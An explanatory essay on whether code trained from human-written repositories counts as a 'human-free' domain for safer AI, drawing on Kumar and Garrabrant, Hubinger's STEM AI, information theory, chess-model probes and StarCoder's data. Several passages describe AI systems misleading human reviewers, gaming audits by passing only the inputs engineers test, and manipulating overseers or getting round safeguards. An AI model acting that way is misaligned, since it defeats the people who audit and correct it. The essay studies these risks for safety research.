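# Does training on human-written code count as training on a human-free formal domain?

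## Why a training domain without people is wanted, and what would count as one

In AI safety research, a human model is anything in an AI system that represents people's behaviour, knowledge, preferences or judgement. Engineers sometimes build one deliberately, for instance by training a system to predict whether a human rater will approve of an answer. A system can also acquire one without its engineers intending it, by learning from text that people wrote. Today's large language models have human models from both sources.

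Some researchers think a powerful system would be safer without knowledge about people, and have proposed training it only on formal subjects that hardly involve them. A human-free domain is a source of training data or tasks that carries little or no information about people. Computer code resembles one because a programming language has a formal semantics, the rules that determine exactly what a program does when it runs, regardless of who wrote it. But the code available for training is written by people. Programmers choose the names, leave comments for their colleagues, and keep their work in repositories, which store a project's files, the history of changes, and notes on why those changes were made.

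Whether training on human-written code counts as training on a human-free domain depends on what excluding people was meant to achieve. The question is also hard to answer by looking at existing systems, because nearly all the strong coding models learned from general text as well as code.

### What could go wrong with a system that knows people

Much of the case for caution comes from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It distinguishes what people want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan because it looks good after an hour's reading. A human model captures the judging procedure. The worry is that a system will learn to satisfy that procedure without giving people what they want.

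Suppose engineers have built an AGI and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. They first run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data from an invented city, and then on more outlandish invented cities to see whether it holds up. It produces designs that look reasonable, with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends largely on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, it had little means of aiming at approval, so a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If the system does model people, its output reflects both transit planning and skill at pleasing engineers, and the engineers' own judgement is a poor way to tell the two apart.

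Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system knows enough about the reviewers to get 90% of its bad designs passed too, that chance falls to 50%, the same as before review, and the engineers can no longer use a pass to tell good designs from bad ones.

Kumar and Garrabrant call the missing check an independent audit and compare it to an exam. A student's mark reflects their knowledge if they study the material, but increasingly reflects their ability to pass exams if they study past papers. Leaving out human models doesn't fully restore independence, because engineers who reject odd-looking designs and debug the system until the oddness goes away are also selecting for whatever gets past them. But they apply that pressure only between versions of the system,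 whereas a system with a human model can optimise against their judgement the whole time it is running.

The general worry has some experimental support. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which language models optimised for human feedback learned to mislead people. But language models start with a great deal of knowledge about people, so these results do not separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the reward.

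The essay's next group of reasons concerns bugs. Even a correct theory of safe AI can be implemented wrongly, and the damage depends on what the faulty system has learned. The simplest case is a wrong sign in the objective. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a small version of this, in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the penalty that keeps the model's output close to natural language. The result was a model that wrote fluently and was optimized for the worst possible output. A puzzle-solver with the same fault would be optimizing for something with no particular connection to what people fear.

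Manipulation also counts as a bug. A system trying to hide its activity or get round its safeguards would do much better with a good psychological model of its overseers, and Kumar and Garrabrant regard a design that models people accurately as close to one that manipulates them. If a system encodes people's values and aims to satisfy them, an outsider can also gain leverage over it by threatening those values.

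The last two reasons are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally, and running it carelessly could then be wrong in itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this mind crime. Also, predicting what a goal-directed reasoner will do can turn into a search through a space that contains goal-directed reasoners, which can leave an unexpected agent inside the system. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this last risk only slightly.

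Two years later Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasized a different reason in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. His strongest reason was the difficulty of distinguishing kinds of thinking inside a running system. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a machine was thinking about physics or about people. But he had no hope that they could tell whether it was modeling its overseers to help them or to manipulate them, so he thought it better to forbid all modeling of people.

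Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, but was more optimistic about spotting it. He also argued that when people oversee and correct how a system reasons, they teach it about themselves. A strict ban on human models therefore rules out a kind of oversight that might add more safety than the ban does. He doubted that systems that know nothing about people could do many of the things people want done.

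### STEM AI, and why code seems to belong in it

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training plan based on this preference, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger hopes the resulting system would be very strong at technical problems but far less able to deceive people. He also hopes that leaving people out would make the model less likely to become an agent itself, since modelling agents makes that more likely.

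Hubinger acknowledges that, in the limit, the best possible STEM AI would probably be malign, because almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire things, such as resources, that bring it into conflict with people. The sandbox isn't a sufficient safeguard either, because a model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create other models that reason about the world outside it. Developers would also need a guarantee that the model contains either no inner optimisation or only myopic optimisation, which picks outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their later consequences.

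STEM AI is also limited in its usefulness. Solving problems like protein folding or nanotechnology might bring enormous benefits, but a system confined to such problems cannot do alignment work, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. Among the eleven proposals, Hubinger attributes this limitation only to STEM AI. STEM AI could speed up the technology for building advanced AI without making the next system any more likely to be safe.

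Something like the training half of the plan exists. The Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) describes Polymathic AI, a project led by Shirley Ho of the Flatiron Institute that builds large models for science instead of text and released one called Walrus in 2025. The project aims to ground models in physical reality.

Hubinger's examples of STEM problems are theorem proving, protein folding and nanotechnology. Code is not among them, but someone might add it because programming is engineering and parts of it are close to mathematics. A machine can also run a program and check the output, so the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant suggested that a STEM AI might get very good at tasks that unlimited computing power could solve by brute force, such as playing the board game Go. Another such task is finding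 a short program that reproduces a given set of inputs and outputs, at least with a cap on running time.

The "behaviorist genie", an older idea related to STEM AI, is an AI that understands material objects and technology but can model minds only in some restricted, approved way. In his entry on it in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that its builders would need, among other things, a reliable way to tell whenever the system is modelling a person. He counts modelling anything that people have partly affected as modelling a person. People write programs, so by that standard a system trained on public code is modelling something human from the start of training, however exact the semantics of the language.

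### Counting bits about people

That standard is very strict, and it would be more useful to know how much a system has learned about people. Garrabrant and Shah talked about this in terms of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If P is some fact about people and D is a body of data, then

I(P; D) = H(P) − H(P | D),

where H(P) is the uncertainty about P beforehand and H(P | D) is what remains once one has seen the data. Kumar and Garrabrant had already used the idea in 2019: an audit loses independence as the mutual information between a system's outputs and the auditors' judgement goes up.

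Suppose programmers come from two equally common schools, and 80% of the first school and 20% of the second put underscores in a variable's name. Before we see any code, our uncertainty about an author's school is one bit, and seeing one variable name removes about 0.28 bits. A repository holds thousands of names, and if authors choose afresh for each name at these rates, ten are enough to guess the school correctly about 98% of the time.

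Information theory also puts an upper limit on what a model can know about people. If facts about people can reach a model only through its training data, the model cannot hold more information about them than the data does. A model trained on data with nothing about people in it would therefore know nothing about them, as long as nothing leaks in through the design of the system or the choice of tasks. (Kumar and Garrabrant suspect that even abstract puzzles carry a little information about whoever designed them.) A model may also learn less than the limit allows, even from data full of information about people.

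In Bensinger's transcript, Shah argued that systems model humans to different degrees. He said that asking whether a system models humans, yes or no, leads to "too many wrong things", and he proposed a scale from 0 to 10. He thought a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its job, with physics low and sales and marketing high. He thought the source of the feedback matters less, but he came to accept one exception during the conversation. Feedback on the process by which a system reached its results carries a lot of information about people, because nobody has a human-independent way of saying what good reasoning looks like, whereas feedback on the results themselves can be nearly independent of people. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information tenfold for a physics system and add 1% for a marketing system, though he said he had made up the tenfold figure.

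Training on code can fall on both sides of that distinction. Rewarding a model for passing tests gives it feedback on results. Training it to predict human-written programs is closer to feedback on process, because a program's text records how somebody broke the problem up, what they named the parts and which order they found natural. Two models that solve the same programming tasks could therefore sit at quite different points on Shah's scale, depending on which kind of training each mostly received.

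The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this kind of difficulty in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). He asked whether keeping a model ignorant of humans would stop it from learning to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly, as its trainers wanted. Complete ignorance would remove one route to the problem, but in practice some information seems bound to leak, because human artefacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Christiano wrote that moderate leakage might be fine but would make him uncomfortable, and he disliked any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps getting smarter.

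In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany wants lawmakers to keep behavioural economics and neuroscience out of training data, but he concedes that an AI might work out the human weaknesses those fields describe from the way people talk to each other.

Filtering training data can leave much of the targeted knowledge in a model. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that it had scored pretraining documents for harmful content and removed the worst. A medium-sized model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on code or prose. Guessing would score 25%, so about two thirds of the margin over guessing remained. Information about people is spread far more widely through human writing than dangerous technical knowledge is, so it is probably harder to filter out.

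The other difficulty is measurement. Mutual information is defined only for things that could have turned out differently. An author's school or skill qualifies because it varies across the authors in a data set, but the general characteristics of humans do not vary this way. As a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out, measuring how much a model knows about humanity would require running the entire training process many times, in worlds with different humans.

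There is also no easy substitute for such a domain. Garrabrant mentioned a method for keeping racial bias out of credit scoring, in which an adversary program tries to predict an applicant's race from the scoring network's last layer and the network learns to prevent this. The method works because race differs between applicants and the adversary cannot see it directly. An adversary that looks for knowledge about humans in general can learn the facts itself, so its correct answers don't show that the network knows them. Garrabrant added that if the adversary has too little time or computing power to learn the facts, the network may be able to hide what it knows.

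Garrabrant did not intend mutual information as the final metric. He called it intractable and thought the right concept, "logical mutual information", had yet to be invented. An audience member suggested discounting whatever follows from physics and other background facts. This seems sensible, since people are physical objects and any model of physics shares some information with them. Counting bits is still a good way to think about the problem, and it is practical for facts that differ between authors.

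### Traces, author variables and models of minds

"Information about people" is a broad term, so it helps to split it into three levels. The lowest is a trace, a statistical mark that people have left in the data, whether or not any model has learned to use it. The next is an author variable, a property such as skill that a model has learned to estimate about whoever produced a piece of data. The highest is a model of minds, a representation of beliefs and goals good enough to predict people outside the training domain, which for a code-trained model means outside code.

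Chess shows the lower two clearly and, like code, has exact rules and records that people made. The rules alone don't determine whether training involves human content. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself need never model a human, as Garrabrant remarked of Go. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, instead trained small language models from scratch on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves, written as text, and learned to predict the next character. Karvonen then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model.

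The probe was still 69.3% accurate on a network of the same size with random weights. That network had learned nothing, so the 69.3% reflects the trace, a difference between strong and weak players that is present in the record of moves and can still be detected after arbitrary arithmetic. Training raised the accuracy to 90.5%. The trained model also used its estimate of skill. When Karvonen shifted its internal activity towards "high skill" in games that began with twenty random moves, its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Shifting it towards low skill in ordinary games cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. The model was trained only to predict the next move, and estimating the players' skill made that easier.

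None of the safety reasons applies directly to a bare trace, because a system cannot exploit what it has not learned. A trace still matters because it sets an upper limit on what a system could learn about people, and because Christiano feared that a more capable learner would eventually extract it.

An author variable does matter for audits within its own domain. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that receives a player's rating and predicts the move a human of that rating would make, blunders included. They picked positions where the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the model's rate of best moves in the lowest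 rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the model represents the threat on the board and also predicts that a weak player will miss it. A code model with a comparable grasp of its reviewers could detect a bug and predict that a junior reviewer would let it through, which an independent audit has to rule out. Such a model would not represent what those reviewers want from life, and the arguments about threats, inverted values and mind crime barely apply to it.

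Those arguments depend on the system having a model of minds. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, which then shape what the models write. The claim concerns models of ordinary language, where people often state their beliefs and wishes. A model of minds, if it carries over to new situations, makes manipulation feasible in any domain and weakens audits of every sort of work. It also means that a system with a sign error in its objective could aim at something terrible, and it makes mind crime and unexpected agents at least conceivable. Threats also require the system to care about the values it represents.

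A system could learn to reason about agents in general, the subject matter of decision theory, from abstract games that contain almost no information about people. A questioner in the 2021 discussion pointed out that such a system might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found this kind of reasoning less alarming than human modelling but still alarming, and Shah agreed that a developer avoiding human modelling should probably exclude it too.

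## What formal semantics fixes about a program and what it leaves open

People write code, but the rules that determine what it does are defined without reference to them, which is the best reason for calling code a formal subject. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), called programming "an exact science" because anyone can in principle deduce from a program's text everything about it, including what will happen when it runs.

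Hoare backed this up with a notation in which P {Q} R means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q finishes. An assignment sets a variable to a new value, and its rule is that whatever must be true of the variable afterwards must already be true of the new value beforehand. For example, for x to be greater than 5 after x := x + 1, x + 1 must be greater than 5 before it. With this rule and a few more for sequences and loops, Hoare proved a theorem about a program that divides x by y. The program repeatedly subtracts y from x, counts the subtractions in q and keeps what remains in r. The theorem is that when the program stops, x = r + y × q and r is less than y. The proof takes twelve lines, and a reader can check them without having an opinion about the program or its author.

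Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, went further and regarded a programming language as a formal system that people should reason about without picturing a computer. He proposed an introductory course in which students would prove their programs correct in a language that the university had deliberately not implemented, so that they would not be tempted to run them.

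Most programmers rely on compilers and tests instead of proofs. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rejects it if it breaks the language's rules. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the inputs somebody tried. But a flattering comment or a reassuring function name, which might sway a human reviewer, doesn't change whether the program compiles or passes its tests. That makes code attractive for the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

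It also fits the distinction Garrabrant and Shah drew between feedback on results and feedback on process. In the conversation Bensinger published, Shah pointed out that developers could take people out even of training methods designed around human judges, by having the judges score only the results or by replacing them with an automated reward function. Shah agreed that this mostly defeats the purpose of those methods, and compared what is left to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. For code, tests can supply the automated reward.

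Learning from results alone has drawbacks. Garrabrant said that a system without human guidance on how to reason has to learn to reason through something like evolution, and may end up working in an alien way that is hard to understand. Shah thought it would usually be so much easier to learn general reasoning from people that developers would do that instead. Human-written programs make learning easier in the same way, since a learner can imitate their authors instead of searching for its own solution to each problem.

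Even a reward based purely on tests may still depend on people. A machine compares the program's actual output with the expected output, but a person usually decided what the expected output should be.

### One function written three ways

Suppose a shop pays its staff by the hour and counts every hour past the fortieth in a week double. A programmer could write this in the language Python:

```
def weekly_pay(hours, rate):
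    overtime = max(0, hours - 40)
    return rate * (hours + overtime)
```

Someone who works 45 hours at 20 an hour gets 1,000. Now replace the names with arbitrary letters:

```
def f(a, b):
    c = max(0, a - 40)
    return b * (a + c)
```

Then change the algorithm as well, so that the program goes through the hours one at a time and adds up the money:

```
def f(a, b):
    t = 0
    for k in range(a):
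        t += b if k < 40 else 2 * b
    return t
```

All three return the same amount for any whole number of hours from zero upwards. Apart from the new function name, which other programs would have to use, the first two also go through the same steps. The third takes longer as the hours go up, but a test of the output alone can't distinguish it from the others. The results differ for negative hours. For example, for −5 hours at 20 an hour, the first two return −100 and the third returns 0. The shop would still call all three equivalent, since nobody works negative hours. So even whether programs do the same thing depends a little on which inputs people care about.

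A human reader loses much more. The first version is obviously about wages, and someone who knows the shop's contracts can check it against them. From the second, the reader can tell only that something costs double beyond 40, which could be electricity or luggage. In the third, the reader also has to work out what the loop computes.

Every version of the program contains the number 40, because changing it would change what the program does. With 38 instead, some people would get different pay. The forty-hour week is a fact about how people organise work, and here it is part of the program's behaviour.

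### Two places where people leave information

Information theory separates the 40 from the names. Let X be the text of a program drawn at random from a collection, and let S be its behaviour, meaning the output it gives for every possible input. (If the program uses the time of day or random numbers, those count as inputs too.) One can count the joint uncertainty about X and S in either order:

H(X, S) = H(X) + H(S | X)

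H(X, S) = H(S) + H(X | S)

The text determines the behaviour, so once we know X there is no uncertainty left about S, and H(S | X) = 0. Therefore

H(X) = H(S) + H(X | S).

H(S) is the uncertainty about what the program does, and H(X | S) is the uncertainty about how its author wrote it, given what it does. Suppose half the programs in a collection calculate pay, a quarter calculate tax and a quarter match people on a dating site. If all the programs for a given job do exactly the same thing, H(S) is 1.5 bits. If there are four equally common ways to write each one, H(X | S) is 2 bits, and the text carries 3.5 bits in total. Rewriting every program in one standard form would reduce H(X | S) to zero and leave H(S) at 1.5 bits.

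People shape both terms. There is some direct evidence of this for H(X | S). In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) observe that `i = i+1` and `i = 1+i` are equivalent to a machine, yet most people would strongly prefer the first. They trained simple statistical language models only on code from popular GitHub projects, then rewrote expressions in other projects without changing their meaning. The models generally gave the rewrites a lower probability than the originals. In a separate experiment, human readers also tended to prefer the forms the models rated more likely. So programmers share habits that the language's semantics doesn't require, and even a simple model can learn them from code.

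Entropy can be a misleading measure of this kind of influence, though. If programmers chose between the two ways of adding one by tossing a coin, the choice would carry one bit. If 95% of them write `i = i+1`, it carries about 0.29 bits, and if they all do, it carries none. A strong shared habit therefore lowers H(X | S) and makes individual authors harder to distinguish, but a model trained on their code still learns what people in general prefer.

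The same is true of H(S). There are 2^1024 functions that take ten yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, and a generator that picked each with equal probability would produce 1,024 bits of uncertainty about behaviour. Almost none of those functions would be useful to anyone. People write the few that are useful to them, so the selection reflects what they want done.

Not all of the bits in a program are about people, of course. If P is some fact about people, the information that program text carries about it splits in the same way:

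I(P; X) = I(P; S) + I(P; X | S).

Removing surface form (everything in the text that can change without changing what the program does) can eliminate only the second term. In practice, part of that term often remains, since experiments that remove names and comments usually keep the author's choice of algorithm.

How much a program's behaviour reveals about people depends on the software. A function that sorts numbers reveals little more than that people like things in order. Payroll software includes working weeks and perhaps parental leave. Tax software may treat married people differently from single people, and a dating site needs some theory of who might like whom. If every name in this code were replaced with a random string, the programs' behaviour would still reflect a society with jobs and marriages. Restricting the training data to functions like sorting would remove more of that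 information than renaming could, but it would also exclude most of the software people use.

### Why a bug needs an intention

All three versions of the function are right if the shop's contracts promise double time for overtime, but wrong if they promise time and a half, because someone who works 45 hours should then get 950. Under Python's semantics, all three return 1,000 either way, and the program doesn't show which rate the contracts promise.

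In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Angius, Primiero and Turner (2025) describe software as a series of levels. The first is an intention, such as wanting a phone app that blocks calls from call centres. The next levels are a specification (a statement of what the program is supposed to do), an algorithm, the program text, the machine code and the running machine. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the levels below it. Most of these relationships can be studied with proofs or tests, but checking a specification against its client's intention would require access to the client's mind.

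If a thing's function is whatever it is able to do, regardless of anyone's intentions, then nothing it does can be called a fault. In the encyclopedia entry's example, the app starts blocking calls from the user's own contacts, and this definition would count that as a new function of the app.

Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of a program should include its purpose. Peter Suber argued that without a purpose nobody could assess whether a program is correct, while William Rapaport replied that a computer doesn't need one to carry out the instructions. A machine can add numbers without understanding that it is adding. Both seem right, because judging a program is a different activity from running it, and only running it is completely formal.

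*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) reaches a similar view by comparing software with tools. A well-designed screwdriver can wear out and stop doing its job. A program, considered apart from the machine that runs it, can't wear out, so when it fails to do its job, the design is at fault. The paper adds that such software may work correctly for a design that nobody intended. One of its examples is a short program that calculates factorials by multiplying a number by the factorial of the number one lower, stopping when it reaches 0. Its specification is to obtain the factorial of an integer. But −1 is an integer, and counting down from −1 never reaches 0. Whether this is a bug depends on whether the person who wrote "integer" had negative numbers in mind.

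### What the programmers know

The gap between a program and what its programmers had in mind may include much more than a missing contract. Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building* that programming mainly produces a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He takes "theory" from Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of something means being able to do it and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

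According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program know how its parts correspond to things in the world. They can justify why each part is the way it is, and when somebody wants a change, they can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur thinks no set of written rules could capture this last ability, because people recognise such similarities much as they recognise faces or tunes.

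His best evidence is the story of a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full program text, with notes and long discussions of the design. Yet in several major cases it proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, when the existing structure already offered a better way. The first group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

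Naur says that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that are all correct, judged only by how the program behaves. Some fit the theory of the program and others are patches stuck on the outside, but all of them pass a test of the program's current behaviour. Someone who prefers a change that fits the theory is giving feedback on process rather than results, and is drawing on knowledge of what the program is for and what people may want from it next.

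If Naur is right, a program's text leaves out some of what its programmers knew, which makes code slightly closer to a human-free domain. But changing a program well requires that missing knowledge, so a system trained only on text would have to reconstruct it or do without. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild this knowledge, which he called the program's theory, from documentation alone.

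That conclusion was too strong to draw from a few cases, and it looks worse now that AI agents routinely modify large programs without advice from the original programmers. But those agents run on general models trained on ordinary prose about shops, contracts and wages as well as on code, so their success doesn't show how much of the theory was in the code.

### Putting a specification in place of the intention

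A formalist can reply that people should write down what they want. Dijkstra thought that a program without a specification was "no more than half a conjecture", and that the programmer's job was to supply both halves, along with a proof. *Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes a passage in which he describes the specification as a firewall between the question of whether people would like a machine that meets it and the question of how to build one, which is mathematics. This division would suit STEM AI well, since people could handle the first question and leave only the second to the system.

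A sorting program's output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order, and that specification covers nearly everything people want from the program apart from speed. But even a simple specification can omit something important. Hoare's division program never stops if the divisor y is zero, because subtracting zero doesn't make the remainder smaller. The theorem still holds, since it only concerns what is true when the program stops. Hoare knew that his rules couldn't prove that a program would finish, and described the theorem as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

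Ordinary requests are often ambiguous as well. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person wants 1, 2, 3, 4, and another wants every 2 removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. Both functions have exact specifications, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that even the best formal version of a request may allow programs the user would reject, because the request probably left out whatever rules them out.

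Experts can miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty result satisfies it even when the lists share elements. The corrected specification says that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Automated checks against sample inputs and outputs caught the mistake, but such checks help only if the samples match what the user wants. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is right.

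Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried to get further without asking the user. One of their tasks is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. They had Qwen3.6-Flash, another general model, write a formal specification thirty times. Five attempts were correct, but eight shared a mistake that allowed −1 for every list, so choosing the most common version would have selected a wrong one. That version would have accepted a buggy program that returns −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, where the right answer is position 1, counting from 0.

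Their solution is to have the model write the specification in two artificial languages with different structures, and to accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On the harder of two sets of programming problems, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 42.9% over the best alternative, without human review of each specification. However, the researchers used reference answers that came with the problems to determine which specifications were correct. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can compare a formula with the user's intention, which only the user knows.

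Larger systems make this harder. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal verification is difficult to justify because real programs change constantly and are so complex to specify. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) recounts how the American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack in 1960. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Smith asked what it would have meant to prove that system correct. If its specification had overlooked the moon, a program could have met the specification and still raised the alarm. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

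A specification can replace the intention behind a program as the standard for judging it, but someone still has to get the specification right. Using a specification also doesn't remove people from the data. A complete specification for payroll would have to define what counts as an hour worked and what happens when someone is ill or has a baby. A system that learned from it would learn about people, even if a proof checker graded all of its output.

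The exchange may still be worthwhile for audits, because persuasion doesn't work on a proof checker. A system can exploit a flaw in the specification, but it doesn't need to know anything about people to do so. A system rewarded for satisfying the faulty specification for common elements might return an empty list every time, and the engineers would probably notice the first time they looked. If it also knew which lists the engineers tend to try, it could answer those correctly and return empty lists for the rest.

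## What a public code corpus contains

Models usually learn from repositories, which contain manuals and arguments as well as programs, rather than from bare functions like the shop's payroll code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, notes that most developers of code models never release their training data. A well-documented exception is StarCoder, a family of models from an open collaboration called BigCode. The paper *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) lists every part of the data with its size. Much stronger models now exist, but the main version, StarCoderBase, is still useful here because it is a code-only model, which BigCode trained from scratch on repository data, including whatever prose the repositories held.

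### StarCoder's training data

The data came from GitHub, a website that hosts code, and only from repositories whose licences allow wide reuse. The developers gave some parts less weight than their size would suggest, and the weighted data divides up like this:

| Part of the data | Share | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Files in programming languages | about 72% | Code, including its comments and names |
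| Markdown | 9.8% | Mostly prose |
| GitHub issues | 7.1% | Mostly prose, with some pasted code |
| Git commits | 4.2% | Code and prose |
| HTML | 3.8% | Code and prose |
| Notebooks | 1.7% | Code and prose |
| TeX and reStructuredText | 1.1% | Mostly prose |
| CSS, JSON and YAML | 0.7% | Page styling, data and settings |

About 18% of the data is therefore mostly prose. More than half of that is Markdown, a simple text format that programmers use for documentation, such as pages explaining what a project does and how to install it. Markdown takes up more of the data than any programming language except Java. Lean, Isabelle and Agda, which are languages for writing proofs that a machine can check, together make up 0.03% of the data.

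Another tenth mixes code and prose. A notebook, for example, alternates explanations with pieces of code and their results.

Even the 72% contains a lot of language meant for people. The published table is organized by file type, so comments and identifiers, the names that programmers choose, count as code. Names alone can fill much of a file. In the first version of the shop's function, names such as `overtime` take up 49 of the 77 visible characters, compared with 8 of 36 in the version with arbitrary letters. The share could be very different in other programs, since this is one short function with descriptive names and no comments.

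The developers' cleaning also raised the human share. Volunteers checked samples of files to confirm that they seemed to be normal code written by humans rather than data or machine-generated text. The developers kept a web page only if text visible to a visitor made up at least a fifth of it, and their filters cut the HTML from 147 to 29 gigabytes. They deleted bots' comments, favoured discussions between at least two people, and dropped changes that came without an explanation. These choices suit a model meant to help programmers, but someone who wanted a human-free domain would do nearly the opposite.

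### What an issue and a commit record

An issue is a discussion thread where people report bugs or ask for features. Its raw record is a series of events, each with a username, a date, a message and an action, such as opening or closing the thread.

Suppose the shop's payroll program is on GitHub. The manager opens an issue complaining that it pays double for overtime, although the rate in the new contracts is time and a half. The programmer replies that the manager asked for double time in January. A third person points out that the night staff are still on the old contracts and asks that nobody cut their pay. The manager agrees, and the programmer changes the rule for the day staff and closes the issue.

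Li and colleagues left the dates out of the training text and replaced the usernames, but they kept the title and the messages in order, and marked which participant wrote each one. To predict this thread well, a model would have to predict a complaint, an excuse and a compromise.

A commit is a recorded change to a repository's files. StarCoder's data represents it as the code before the change, the commit message (a note on what the change does or why someone made it) and the code after. The shop's message might read "Pay day staff time and a half under new contracts". The code shows that the overtime rate changed, but only the message gives the reason. A repository's history might therefore settle which rate the contracts promised, which Python's semantics couldn't do. So programmers do write down some of the knowledge that Naur located in their heads, though a one-line message can't hold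 much of it.

### Personal data and star counts

Code also contains information that identifies people. Li and colleagues paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. The workers marked 22,950 items, or nearly two per file. About 70% of these were names or email addresses, and the rest included passwords and IP addresses. The average in ordinary code is probably lower, because the researchers chose 7,100 of the files by searching automatically for personal data.

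They then trained a small model on these labels and used it to replace names, email addresses, passwords and keys with placeholders. In tests it found 97% of the names. It was much worse at recognising usernames in source files, so the developers left those in. To avoid false alarms, they removed only names with a space in them, so a comment that thanks "Dave" would remain.

In discussion threads, participants' usernames were replaced with numbered labels, `username_0` for the first participant, `username_1` for the second, and so on. Each person kept the same label throughout a thread. People who were mentioned but never posted kept their usernames. As a result, a model can't easily connect what one person wrote in different threads, but it can still follow someone who complains, listens and gives way within a single thread. This is reasonable privacy protection, but it does little to prevent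 human modelling, because the text still shows what people want and how they argue.

The full version of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a collection of code from 224 million repositories, contains the files as they appeared on GitHub, including any passwords and email addresses. The smaller version intended for training replaces these with placeholders but still lists each repository under its owner's username.

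StarCoder's developers also added metadata before the text of source files, including the repository's name, the file's name and the repository's star count, each with a probability of 20%. A repository's name can reveal what a program is for even when the code doesn't. GitHub users star projects they like or want to follow, so a star count is a rough measure of people's approval. The developers grouped the counts into five bands, from 0 to over 1,000. A model that sees the band with the code can learn what popular code looks like, which it couldn't learn by running the program.

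Stars can also influence which code gets into a corpus. When The Stack v3's developers found several nearly identical files, they kept the copy from the repository with the most stars.

### Has the share of discussion grown?

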